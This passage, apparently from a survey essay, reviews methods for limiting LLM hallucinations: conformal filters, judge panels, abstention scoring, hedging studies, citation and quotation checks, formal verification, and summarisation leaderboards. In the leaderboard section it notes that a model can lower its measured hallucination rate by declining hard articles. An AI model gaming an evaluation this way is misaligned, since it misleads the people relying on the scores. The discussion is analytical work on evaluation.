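Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, tested the filter on models that answer from a supplied text. ("RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, another name for retrieval grounding.) They gave every model a reference that was meant to be sufficient for the answer, so failed searches couldn't explain the results. There were three tasks:

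- Writing biographies of 601 people from their Wikipedia pages.
- Solving competition mathematics problems, with background notes written by a model. Most tests used 1,050 problems.
- Answering questions that people had typed into search engines, with a passage containing the answer. Most tests used 1,000 questions.

The experiments used 13 open models ranging from 135 million to 117 billion parameters. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano, split the outputs into claims, labelled them and merged the ones that were kept.

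At strict targets the filter often returned nothing, and it kept few of the true claims whichever scorer it used. This is because the calibration step sets a high threshold. In the clinic's example, the threshold is the tenth-highest of the 100 scores, so every later claim has to score above one of the most convincing errors in the calibration set, and many true claims don't.

Other experiments measured the loss. In *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) study a version of the filter for multi-step reasoning, which also deletes any claim that depends on a deleted one. With hand-designed scores and α below 0.1, it removed up to 60% of the true claims. In Rubashevskii and colleagues' experiments, the standard filter removed more than 80% of the correct claims, even with a target of only 80%. That figure probably overstates the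 loss for an intermediary, because the scores came from the model's own word probabilities and not from a comparison with a source. Chen and colleagues found that scorers kept more true claims when given the reference.

Larger scorers were not reliably better. In one family of models, the 0.6-billion-parameter version did as well as the 32-billion-parameter one. On the biographies, a 184-million-parameter program trained only to judge whether one text supports another performed about as well as a 20-billion-parameter language model, with about a thirtieth of the computation by the paper's own operation counts. So the filter's computing requirements need not be an obstacle.

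Chen and colleagues also checked how much of the lost usefulness the filter caused. They measured how often the filtered text still contained enough to answer the question, first over all cases and then only over cases where the unfiltered text had contained enough. The second figure can't be lower than the first, but the gap was especially wide for small models on the mathematics problems, which means that many of those answers were inadequate before filtering.

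Chen and colleagues next broke the exchangeability assumption on purpose, calibrating the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and then applying it to the output of other models. The share of fully correct outputs could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and it fell a long way on the mathematics problems. Some scorers still worked with one model, though they deleted many more true claims, but did worse with another. Chen and colleagues conclude that calibration data must come from the same model and scorer that will be used. A clinic would therefore have to label a new calibration set whenever its supplier updated the model.

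Another test replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with plausible falsehoods, called distractors, but left the calibration set unchanged. The share of fully correct outputs fell sharply as the number of distractors rose, and on the mathematics problems it dropped rapidly even at 10%. The test is harsh, since it adds far more errors than the filter was set up to handle. But an operator may not know when something similar happens in practice, for example when a department starts sending a new kind of form that the model often misreads.

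Adding distractors to the calibration set helped only if there were enough of them. When distractors made up 25% of the test claims, calibrating with 10% distractors still missed the target. Calibrating with 25% met it but left many more answers empty.

The guarantee also depends on how claims are labelled as correct or wrong. Two graduate students labelled 200 claims from the biographies and agreed on 73% of them, while gpt-5-nano agreed with each student on about 77%. The model is therefore about as good a labeller as a student. But if careful readers disagree on a quarter of the claims, a promise that 95% of messages contain no claim labelled "wrong" is weaker than a promise that 95% contain no false claim. The problem is worse at strict settings, where a few labels at the top of the list decide the threshold.

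### Attempts at repair

Several groups tried in 2026 to fix these weaknesses, and each repair has its own assumptions.

The simplest way to keep more true claims is to improve the scores. Hittesdorf and colleagues replace the filter's yes-or-no steps with smooth approximations during training, so that a scorer can learn scores that keep more true claims. They then use the trained scorer in the original filter, so the guarantee still holds. The trained scorer kept up to 141% more true claims than the hand-designed one on mathematics problems and up to 61% more on a mixed set of questions. The method requires additional labelled data, and the guarantee still depends on future cases resembling past ones.

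Rubashevskii and colleagues address the uneven results between categories by training a small network to predict, from the wording of a request, how strict the threshold needs to be, and then calibrating on separate examples. With Gemma-3 12B and a target of 80%, the categories ranged from 78% to 81%, instead of from 65% to 88%. However, the proven guarantee still covers only the overall average, and the filter still removed about 81% of the correct claims. The improvement also required several hundred labelled texts per category.

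A guarantee for each individual message would be better, but Ye, Pan and Li (2026) note in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* that an exact one is impossible without further assumptions. A finite set of examples can't show how the model behaves on every possible input. Their method instead provides coverage for groups that the operator describes in advance, such as long messages or messages from one department. Because the threshold depends on which calibration examples happen to be drawn, a second version ensures that the threshold in use meets the target with a probability the operator chooses. This version requires a stricter setting, and halving the extra strictness takes about four times as many examples. It also assumes that the scores change smoothly.

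Ye and colleagues' system samples several answers and returns a set of them, guaranteeing only that at least one is correct. That works for a mathematics problem if the user can check the candidates, but it is less useful when the model is an intermediary. A patient who receives five summaries, one of which is right, is hardly better off than with no summary.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, try to correct for a mismatch between calibration and use. They collect unlabelled requests from the new setting and train a classifier to distinguish them from the old ones. Calibration examples that look like the new requests then get more weight in choosing the threshold. The method raised typical coverage for all 16 models they tested when they calibrated on one school or university subject and tested on another. But the guarantee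 becomes

coverage ≥ 1 − α − gap,

where the gap depends on how differently the scores behave in the two settings. Nobody can measure the gap without labels from the new setting, which are exactly what is missing. The tests were also limited to multiple-choice questions with six options, and Lin and colleagues say that free text would need new scores and new ways of evaluating the results.

Emmenegger and colleagues filter whole answers instead of cutting parts out of them. Their system samples 20 answers, multiplies the claim scores within each one and discards any answer whose product falls below a calibrated threshold. It then chooses at random between abstaining, which has a fixed weight of 0.1, and the remaining answers, which each have a weight of 0.045 (0.9 divided by 20). The system therefore abstains 10% of the time if all 20 answers remain and about 69% of the time if only one does.

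The advantage is that the reader gets either a whole answer or none. On mathematics problems, the ordinary filter produced incomplete solutions at very high rates once the target reached 60%, and a proof with missing lines is useless. The new method did better, and the solutions it gave became more complete as the target rose. On biographies the result was mixed. A model acting as judge rated heavily cut biographies above refusals, and the answers the new method gave were slightly less likely to be free of errors. This can happen because this guarantee, too, counts abstentions as correct.

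The method still needs labelled examples and exchangeable requests. Its guarantee is exact only if the system picks its answer from a finite set of samples in the way described. Other systems approach the guarantee as the number of samples grows. For short messages where every sentence matters, though, all-or-nothing seems the better design, because a patient who receives half a summary, unlike one who receives none, does not know to read the original or call the clinic.

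### Repeating the question and judging the answers

In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026) reach a stated error rate without a calibration set. Their method is for what they call specific tasks, where the input is fixed and a fixed rule decides whether an answer is correct, such as finding the appointment date in a letter.

The first step is to ask the same question N times, each time in a fresh context. If each answer is correct with probability p, and the answers are independent, then the probability that all of them are wrong is

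(1 − p)ᴺ.

With p = 0.9 and three attempts, this is one in 1,000. But a correct answer somewhere in the pile is no use until someone finds it, so the second step is to have a language model judge each answer. Let a be the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer and b the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The probability that it accepts none of the N answers is

(1 − [pa + (1 − p)b])ᴺ,

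and if the system picks at random from the accepted answers, the probability that its choice is wrong is

(1 − p)b / [pa + (1 − p)b].

Suppose that 90% of the answers are correct and the judge is right 75% of the time, so a = 0.75 and b = 0.25. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 are correct and the judge accepts 675 of them. It also accepts 25 of the 100 wrong ones. Even this mediocre judge therefore helps, reducing the error rate from 10% to 25/700, or 3.6%, among the answers it accepts.

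The last formula doesn't include the number of repetitions, so asking more often doesn't make the accepted answers more reliable. It does make the system less likely to end up without an accepted answer. To improve reliability, Rautenberg and Schippkus send the answers that pass the first judge to a panel of K further judges, which decides by majority vote. Multiplying a and b by the panel's acceptance rates gives the new error rate. With three further judges of the same quality it is 0.7%, and with 17 it is about 0.05%. As long as each judge accepts less than half of the wrong answers, the panel's false acceptance rate falls exponentially as judges are added.

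They confirmed these formulas on three tasks in which a small model had to return a particular word from a short text. The judge, however, was a program that took the true label and flipped it at random a quarter of the time, so the errors of different judges were independent by construction. The close match between prediction and experiment confirms the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that real judges make independent mistakes.

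Real judges often won't. Suppose a British doctor writes "repeat scan in 10/7", medical shorthand for 10 days, and the model reads it as a date. Even in a fresh context, the same model is likely to misread the same characters again, and a judge built from that model will probably agree. If 5 messages in 100 contain shorthand that the model and all the judges misread in the same way, at least 5% of the final answers will be wrong, no matter how many attempts or judges the system uses. With the average values of p, a and b over all the messages, the formulas would still give an error rate that approaches zero. But they are valid only for one message at a time, and for these five messages p is zero and b is one.

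Judges of a different design might make fewer of the same mistakes, but two models trained on much the same text could still misread the same shorthand. An operator would therefore have to measure how often they fail on the same cases, which requires the labelled examples that the method was supposed to avoid.

A more basic difficulty is that free summaries have no fixed test of correctness. In the simplest case that Rautenberg and Schippkus describe, the judge only has to decide whether an answer is exactly the right word, so the operator must already know that word. Otherwise, the judge has to work from the source. That is manageable for an appointment date, but a summary can be worded correctly in many ways, and judging one means deciding whether the source supports every claim and whether anything important is missing. How well models do this is a separate empirical question. An intermediary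 could still use the method for specific tasks within a message, such as stating the number of days, the dose or whether the scan is of the left or right wrist. These are among the details where an error matters most.

### Declining to answer

All these methods rely on leaving something out when support looks weak. A model could also do this by itself, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it would do so more often if tests stopped rewarding guesses. Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions, and both can answer 70 correctly without guessing. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 30, while the second guesses and gets 3 of them right. Under ordinary marking, the second model scores 73 and the first scores 70.

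Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and to tell the model how the marking works. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. The best strategy is to answer when confidence is above the target and otherwise to decline. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, 75% gives 3, 90% gives 9 and 99% gives 99. With a target of 75%, the guessing model in the example loses 81 points for its 27 wrong guesses and finishes on −8, while the cautious one keeps its 70.

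A confidence target changes a model's incentives, but it doesn't guarantee an error rate. A model that is confident in its wrong answers will still give them and incur the penalty. The target helps a reader only if the model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy, and reinforcement learning can weaken that match.

The scoring also needs an adjustment for intermediaries, because it doesn't penalize silence, and omissions can do harm. Suppose the target is 90%, so that a wrong claim loses 9 points, but leaving out the clinic's advice about another scan loses 4. The model should then include the advice whenever p − 9(1 − p) is greater than −4, which means whenever it is more than 50% confident. The right threshold depends on what the reader would lose, so it will differ from one sentence to the next, and a single α for a whole message can't reflect this.

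### Whether hedging tracks errors

A model could mark an uncertain claim with "probably" or "I think" instead of stating it outright or dropping it, and the reader could check the marked claims. This would work if models hedged mainly when they were wrong.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested this on five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Human raters recorded whether each answer was right and whether it contained a hedge.

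The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, so a reader who checked only the hedged answers would miss three-quarters of the errors. Hedges did carry some information. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and a hedged answer was wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an unhedged one. But the wording separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. Sadi and colleagues scored it at 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

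The incomplete questions are the closest parallel to an unclear source. The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 52% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions. They hedged 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of those to complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned that something was missing or stated what the model had assumed.

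These results may overstate the problem for intermediaries. The models answered from memory and were told to be concise, and the three that can reason before answering ran at their lowest reasoning setting. The questions were also hard, and some came from a collection designed to provoke common misconceptions. Still, Gemma 4 31B, the model that hedged best, left 61% of its wrong answers unhedged.

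Hedging has another drawback when the model passes on someone else's words, because sources contain hedges of their own. If the summary reads "You may need another scan", the patient can't tell whether the clinic wrote "may" or the model added it.

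## The view that output can be tied to its source

Statistical filters let some errors reach readers but limit how many. The third view is that a system can exclude unsupported content altogether if it ties all its output to the source. Copying the source word for word would do this, but proponents hope to constrain a language model in a similar way and still get something more useful than a copy. The loosest method gives the model the relevant documents and asks it to answer from them. The strictest translates both the source and the answer into logic, so that a program can prove that the answer follows from the source.

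### Giving the model the documents

Retrieval grounding usually has four steps:

1. Software splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them by their words or their approximate meaning.
2. When a user asks a question, the software searches the index and picks the few passages that match best.
3. It adds these passages to the model's context, along with the question and an instruction to answer from them.
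4. The model writes an answer.

If the user supplies the document, as when a patient pastes in the clinic's message, the first two steps are unnecessary. In both cases the system can guarantee that certain text was in the context when the model wrote its answer, but not that the answer is faithful to it.

The search can return the wrong document. A patient who asks about a wrist scan might get an answer based on last year's letter about the other wrist. If the answer is faithful to that letter, comparing the two won't reveal the error. Conformal filtering misses it too if it scores claims against whatever the search returned.

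The right document may also lack the answer. The clinic's message doesn't mention painkillers, so a patient who asks which one to take should learn that the message doesn't cover this. AIMultiple, an industry analyst site, tested this in 2026 with 204 questions that asked for figures missing from the supplied text. The questions were based on financial articles published after the models' training data ended. Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, handled all 204 correctly. GPT-5.4 mini, a much smaller model, was right on 34% of the questions whose article was in the middle of the text and 28% of those whose article was at the end. The best models seem to have largely overcome this problem, at least for missing figures, but a company that processes millions of messages may well choose a cheaper model.

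Finally, the model can ignore a good document or blend it with what it learned in training. Recent models mostly follow the text they are given, as the experiments with conflicting passages showed, so blending is probably the greater risk. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a news item reports that Apple's shares reached a record high after strong international sales. The unsupported claim is that demand for the iPhone X in emerging markets was partly responsible. This could be true, and it fits the story so well that a reader would have no reason to suspect it came from elsewhere.

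### What web search fixes

*HalluHard*, a benchmark released in February 2026, tests models that must find their own sources and cite them for factual claims. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two more questions. An automated judge searches the web, reads the cited material and decides whether it supports each claim. To limit the cost, the researchers scored 100 of the opening questions in each subject other than programming, and five claims from each answer.

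The results for research questions separate two kinds of error, and one claim can have both. In a reference error, the cited work itself is wrong, for example because it doesn't exist. In a content error, the cited work doesn't support the claim.

| Model | Web search | Reference errors | Content errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7.0% | 29.5% |
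| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | No | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | Yes | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search cut reference errors by 82% for Opus 4.5 and 77% for GPT-5.2, but it cut content errors by only 65% and 30%. The researchers suggest this is because paper titles appear all over the web, while detailed findings often appear only in the full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from a search result, so they often cited papers they hadn't read. Opus 4.5 relied more on encyclopedic pages and GPT-5.2 more on research papers, which probably explains why GPT-5.2 made more content errors.

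A model that has the whole source in its context doesn't have this problem, so 29.5% is too pessimistic for someone using a model to summarise a letter. The figure is more relevant to research assistants that search for papers and report what those papers found, because users may assume the model has read the papers it cites.

The benefit of search also varied by subject. With search, Opus 4.5's error rate fell from 85.6% to 29.2% on medical guidelines, but only from 44.8% to 33.0% on legal cases, and it rose from 25.7% to 29.0% on programming. GPT-5.2's rate halved on programming and rose by two points on legal cases. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation, since each answer becomes part of the context for the next.

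The models in *HalluHard* are now about a year old. Without search, the average error rate fell as models became more capable, from 85% for GPT-5 nano to 72% for GPT-5 and 59% for GPT-5.2, so current models would probably beat Opus 4.5. The questions are also unusually hard. OpenAI reported error rates of about 1% or less for the reasoning version of GPT-5, with browsing, on LongFact and FActScore, two sets of open-ended factual questions. Those rates measure factuality, while *HalluHard* also requires the cited source to support the claim. A true statement attributed to the wrong paper therefore counts as an error, as it should for a reader who wants to know what a particular paper found.

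### Citing a source for each claim

A program can prevent invented references by numbering the retrieved passages, requiring the model to cite by number, and rejecting any answer that cites a number not on the list. Every citation then leads to a real passage, but the passage may not support the claim.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes these two failures and cites other benchmarks' results for the second. On 100 PhD-level research tasks, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another 100 tasks, taken from real use of the search service Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The two benchmarks measure different things, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Even at 94%, a report with 50 citations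 would have about three that don't support their claims.

Researchers score citations by precision and recall. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) traces the versions used for individual claims to ALCE, a 2023 benchmark. Roughly, recall is the share of claims that their citations adequately support, and precision is the share of citations that contribute support. Neither measure detects omissions, so "Your left wrist is not broken", with a citation to the clinic's message, gets full marks on both.

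Citations can also make a summary that wrongly combines passages look well supported. A summariser that mixed up the hypothetical bank's business in London and Frankfurt could still cite a real, relevant passage for each city, and a reader who glanced at the passages would recognise most of the words.

Some citations point to a real source that doesn't support the claim. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* addresses this by checking each claim again against its cited passage. This is sensible, and citations make it much easier because the checker has only one passage to read. But the checker is another model, so its judgement doesn't prove that the passage supports the claim.

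### Letting a program do the quoting

A program can ensure that a model's quotations match the source word for word. In one method, the program numbers the sentences in the source, the model returns the numbers of the sentences to quote, and the program copies those sentences, so the model never types the quotation. In another, the model writes the quotation, and the program searches the source for that exact string of characters and rejects the answer if it isn't there.

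This is a guarantee in the strict sense, and it holds however bad the model is. It assumes only that the program works and that its copy of the source is accurate, which may not be true of a scanned letter. But it doesn't cover the choice of what to quote. All three of these quotations match the clinic's message exactly:

| Quotation | What a patient might conclude |
|---|---|
| "fracture in the left wrist" | The wrist is broken. |
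| "Repeat the scan in 10 days" | I need another scan even if the pain goes away. |
| "No fracture in the left wrist." | I don't need to do anything else. |

A rule that the program may copy only whole sentences excludes the first two but allows the third. In longer documents, a whole sentence can be just as misleading as a fragment. A specialist might write "The first hospital reported a fracture. I disagree." Quoting only the first sentence would reverse the specialist's opinion. The program could always include the neighbouring sentences, but an important exception may be several pages away, and the more text the program adds, the less reading it saves.

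Some systems also accept approximate matches with the source. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes one for businesses that compares extracted values with the source, exactly or approximately, and checks that figures which depend on each other are consistent. The paper tests a simplified version that combines these checks into a weighted score and abstains when the score is too low. It sets the threshold using 15,090 model responses in which people had marked unsupported and contradicted passages, and tests the system on another 2,700. The threshold balances missed hallucinations against false alarms, so some of each will remain. Despite the title, this is a detector with an error rate, much like the filters that use a calibration set.

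Approximate matching is useful for small differences in spelling, but it could also match "10 days" with "19 days", which differ by only one character. Even an exact match on a value proves little about the sentence around it. "Take 10 tablets" would pass a check on the number alone, because 10 also appears in the clinic's message.

Pure quotation also removes most of the reason for having an intermediary. An exact copy doesn't help a patient who can't read English or doesn't know what a fracture is. One compromise is to copy only the details where a small mistake matters most. The model writes "If it still hurts in ___, have another scan", and a program fills the gap from the source. The patient sees an interval the clinic wrote, though if the clinic's message contains several intervals, the program could still insert the wrong one.

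### Proving that an answer follows from the rules

Logic-based checking lets the model phrase its answer freely, then tries to prove that the answer is consistent with the source. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells one such service, called Automated Reasoning checks. AWS announced a preview in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), promising "verifiable proof" that a response is accurate. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), it announced the general release and promised "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that responses follow a company's rules.

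AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* explains that a customer starts by uploading a document that contains rules, such as a benefits handbook, and language models extract a formal policy from it. The policy consists of variables, each with a name, type and description, and logical rules that connect them. AWS translates the rules back into ordinary language so that people without training in logic can correct them. A fidelity report links each rule to the statements it came from. Once the customer has tested the policy, a language model translates each new question and answer into the policy's variables, and software checks the translation against the rules.

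According to *VERAFI* (2025), the service implements 2025 research by Bayless and colleagues. In that research, language models translate text into SMT-LIB, a standard notation for SMT solvers. These programs check whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together.

Suppose a clinic's rule is that patients need another scan if their wrist still hurts after 10 days. The policy could have two true-or-false variables: *pain*, meaning that the wrist still hurts after 10 days, and *scan*, meaning that the patient needs another scan. The rule would be

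pain → scan,

which means that *scan* must be true whenever *pain* is. A patient reports that the wrist still hurts after 10 days, and the model answers that another scan is necessary. To prove the answer, the solver assumes the opposite. It looks for values that satisfy the rule while *pain* is true and *scan* is false. No such values exist, so the answer follows from the rule. To find out whether an answer contradicts the rules, the solver instead adds the answer itself and checks whether everything can still be true.

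A solver is unnecessary for two variables but useful when many conditions interact, as in mortgage approvals or insurance eligibility. A citation or quotation isn't enough to answer questions like these. However, AWS warns that the solver can time out or report that a problem is too complex, particularly when the rules involve exponents or irrational numbers.

The usual alternative is to have a second language model judge the first one's answer. HKU SPACE's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* argues that one probabilistic system can't formally guarantee another. *Position* (2026) makes the same case more generally. If the final check is a sound symbolic program, one that never accepts an invalid result, it doesn't matter that an unreliable model produced the proposal. A learned judge is only probabilistically sound, and the paper considers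 even strong judges too prone to accepting errors when the tolerable violation rate is below 1%. Its example of success is a system that proved 95% of the problems in miniF2F, a standard collection of mathematics problems, with the proof checker Lean certifying each accepted step.

### The translation into logic

The solver's proof concerns formulas, and a language model wrote the formulas. The clinic's rule could also become

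pain ↔ scan,

which adds that a patient without pain doesn't need another scan. The choice makes no difference to a patient in pain, but it does when the pain has gone and the model recommends a scan anyway.

| Formula for the rule | "You need another scan", patient in pain | "You need another scan", patient without pain |
|---|---|---|
| pain → scan | Proved | Neither proved nor contradicted |
| pain ↔ scan | Proved | Contradicted |

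The solver works correctly in all of these cases. The English word "if" can have either meaning, and most patients would probably assume the second. Whether the solver catches the bad advice depends on which formula the translating model produced.

Lean has an easier task in this respect. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) points out that theorems are self-contained and unambiguous, whereas requirements in ordinary language often leave something open. It adds that researchers rarely examine the translation step, and it proposes two tests. The first is to translate the same requirement several times and use a solver to check whether the translations are equivalent. If some use → and others ↔, a person can decide which is right. The second is to have a model describe the formula in English and translate that description back into logic, then use a solver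 to compare the two formulas.

A round trip catches changes in meaning introduced after the first formula but can miss an error in that formula. Suppose the clinic meant → and the model wrote ↔. The model could correctly describe its formula as "exactly when" and translate that back to ↔, so the formula would pass the test. Comparing several translations is more likely to catch this error, unless the model misreads the sentence the same way every time.

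*Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (2026) aims to make the translation itself more accurate. To build a dataset of examples, it uses a language model to extract rules from policy documents, write questions and answers about them, and translate these into SMT-LIB. A program can verify that each example is valid SMT-LIB, but this only shows that a solver can parse it. If the model misinterprets "if", its translations will contain the same error.

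AWS acknowledges that the accuracy of its checks depends on the translation. CloudThat's *Minimize AI Hallucinations with Automated Reasoning Checks*, a consultancy's article, reports that the service claims "up to 99% verification accuracy". That figure is odd for something described as "proof", since a sound solver doesn't get one proof in a hundred wrong. The missing 1% presumably comes mostly from the translation. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), which combines language models and formal proof to check computer programs, is more careful and does not call its method end-to-end verification, partly because some of the translations lack formal backing.

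People can at least review the translation of the document, because it happens once. A model has to translate each new answer while a user is waiting, so people can't review those translations first. Testing beforehand can show how often they go wrong, but then the guarantee about any one answer is statistical again.

The proof also covers only what the policy has variables for. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which the service may mark as valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. Similarly, if the clinic's policy has variables only for pain and scans, "Your wrist is sprained, and you need another scan because it still hurts" could pass, because the solver would prove the second half without checking whether the wrist is sprained.

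Some intermediaries can work within these limits more easily than others. It is practical for a company to review and test a policy for a handbook that thousands of employees ask about, but not for a clinic to do so for every message about a wrist. AWS also asks for well-structured documents with unambiguous rules, accepts at most 50,000 characters at a time and supports only US English. The service reports its findings but doesn't block answers, so the customer's own software has to handle failed checks.

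### ProtoMedAgent's theorem

*ProtoMedAgent* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and colleagues, 2026) presents a medical reporting system of the same name, with a theorem that would rule out ungrounded comparisons in freely worded text if its assumptions held. The researchers tested the system on bone scans and records from a set of 4,160 British patients. A separate model classifies each patient's bone density and finds similar reference cases. A vision model lists the scan's features, and a program compares the list with those of the reference cases to find which features match and which differ. A language model called the Scribe then writes a report, and a Critic checks it and sends it back for revision until it passes.

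Let R be a report, E the permitted evidence, including the program's comparisons, and φ a function that extracts the set of atomic claims from a report. The Critic in the theorem accepts a report only if

φ(R) ⊆ E,

meaning that every extracted claim is in the evidence. It follows immediately that an accepted report has no extracted claim outside the evidence. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues conclude that the probability of an ungrounded comparison is "exactly 0".

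That conclusion depends on φ finding every claim. Let C(R) be the claims that a careful reader would find in the report. The reader needs C(R) ⊆ E, and the theorem guarantees this only if φ extracts everything in C(R) without changing its meaning. In the wrist message, a φ that missed the word "sprained" would let the invented sprain through, and the theorem would still be true. The proof therefore moves the problem of hallucination to the component that extracts the claims, which can itself omit or misread them if it is a language model.

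The system in the experiments also differs from the one in the theorem. The theorem requires a strict, deterministic Critic that either accepts or rejects a report. In the experiments, Lopez Pellicer and colleagues use a language model to check for wrong formatting, bad citations, inconsistent values and statements that don't follow from the evidence, and the Critic adds up penalties for these faults.

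In the experiments, 91.2% of the differences the reports asserted between patients and reference cases matched those the program had computed, though the theorem would lead a reader to expect 100%. A model given the same evidence through ordinary retrieval grounding scored 46.2%, and one with additional training for the task scored 63.1%. This large improvement suggests that restricting a model to a computed list of facts is worthwhile even if the proof doesn't apply to the implemented system.

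The reports included 78.0% of the computed differences. Like the conformal guarantee, the theorem allows omissions and even an empty report. It also doesn't guarantee that the evidence is correct, as Lopez Pellicer and colleagues say explicitly. If the vision model misreads the scan, the Scribe can write a perfectly grounded report about features that aren't there.

### How much the model may rephrase

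Each method proves more only by leaving the model less freedom or by relying on a translation that nobody has proved correct. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) describes this trade-off in translating English into a logic for statements about time. Templates are reliable but can express little, while neural networks handle varied language without any guarantee of correctness. In the paper's system, a model translates English into an intermediate form, which a program then converts into logic while preserving its structure. The conversion is safe by construction, but the translation still depends on the model's understanding of English, even though the model is trained with rewards based on formal verification results.

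The trade-off is much less severe when the source is already formal. An access control policy, for example, is a set of rules for who may do what in a computer system, and a program can determine exactly what it means. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that computes exactly which requests a policy allows and has a language model simplify the description. The tool then counts requests to measure how closely the simplified description matches the policy. If the match falls below the user's threshold, the tool shows the exact description instead.

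In one tool, a language model summarises a source and a program measures the fidelity of each summary, without a calibration set or a second model as judge. In a user study, the tool raised people's accuracy in reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93% on the hardest sub-task. A summary with a high overall match could still contain an important mistake, because one wrongly allowed request may matter more than a million harmless ones. Requiring a 100% match would exclude such mistakes, but it would also reject more simplifications.

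An ordinary letter has no formal version to check a summary against, but the sender could create one. Suppose the clinic's staff fill in a form with the side of the body, whether there is a fracture, the number of days and the condition for another scan. A program could turn these entries into the faithful plain-language summary with a fixed template, without a language model. If a language model fills in the form from the doctor's free text, the uncertainty returns. Software can force the model to enter either "left" or "right" by blocking every other token, but Lopez Pellicer and colleagues note that with such tools, a valid structure doesn't guarantee faithful content.

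The form also limits what the clinic can tell its patients. If a doctor wants to add "Come back sooner if your fingers go numb" and there is no field for it, the template will always leave it out.

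## The view that low measured error rates are enough

The fourth view is that a low measured error rate is enough. A clinic whose messages don't fit a form could pick a good model, let it write freely and count its mistakes. People have always passed on messages without a guarantee. Receptionists mishear, doctors leave things out of letters, and patients misread them. On this view, a model therefore only has to do about as well as whatever it replaces, and anyone can check this by reviewing a sample of its output.

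Suppose 4 in 100 patients who read the clinic's own message are wrong about what to do next, compared with 2 in 100 who read the model's version, counting both the model's errors and the patients' own. Among 10,000 patients, a clinic that rejected the model because nobody can guarantee its output would leave 400 misinformed instead of 200. These figures are made up, but Alabed and colleagues' review of simplified radiology reports makes such a benefit plausible.

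Whether an error rate is low enough depends on what people would have without the model. A patient who can't read English might otherwise get no message at all, in which case even a mediocre translation is an improvement. Someone who asks a chatbot about the news could instead read an article that a journalist wrote and an editor checked.

A person's errors also differ from a model's in ways that an error rate doesn't measure. A patient who misreads a letter can reread it, but one who has only a model's summary can't check it against the original. And a thousand receptionists make different mistakes, whereas a model that serves a thousand clinics may misread the same abbreviation in all of them. Such a shared error is worse until somebody notices it, but it is then easier to fix because one correction can reach every clinic.

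### How a summarisation leaderboard works

The best-known measurements come from Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations and has ranked models since 2023. Vectara gives every model the same unpublished articles and the same prompt, which asks for a summary of each article that uses only the information given, infers nothing, and stays within 20% of the original length. A program called HHEM then scores each summary from 0 to 1 for how well the article supports it. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5.

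Vectara's hallucination rate leaves out articles that the model declines to summarise, so a model can lower its rate by refusing the hard ones. Suppose a model refuses 50 articles out of 1,000 and hallucinates in 31 of the other 950, a rate of 3.3%. If it had attempted those 50 and hallucinated in half of them, its rate would have been 5.6%. Vectara therefore also publishes an answer rate, and its late-2025 list of the top 25 models includes only those that answered at least 95% of the time. The hallucination rate also doesn't count information that a summary omits.

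Until late 2025 the collection had 1,000 articles, and the best models rarely failed on them. A copy of the table from August 2025 at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, shows error rates of 0.6% to 0.9% for the leading models, a difference of about three articles. A model with a true rate of 0.75% could produce anywhere from 3 to 13 bad summaries in 1,000 by chance, so the order of the leading models was very weak evidence of which was more reliable.

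Vectara's replacement collection has over 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are complex, such as a technical manual for a chip. The lowest hallucination rate on the new collection was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its most capable model, had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1, all of which can reason before answering, also exceeded 10%. Rates were higher on complex articles and tended to rise with article length.

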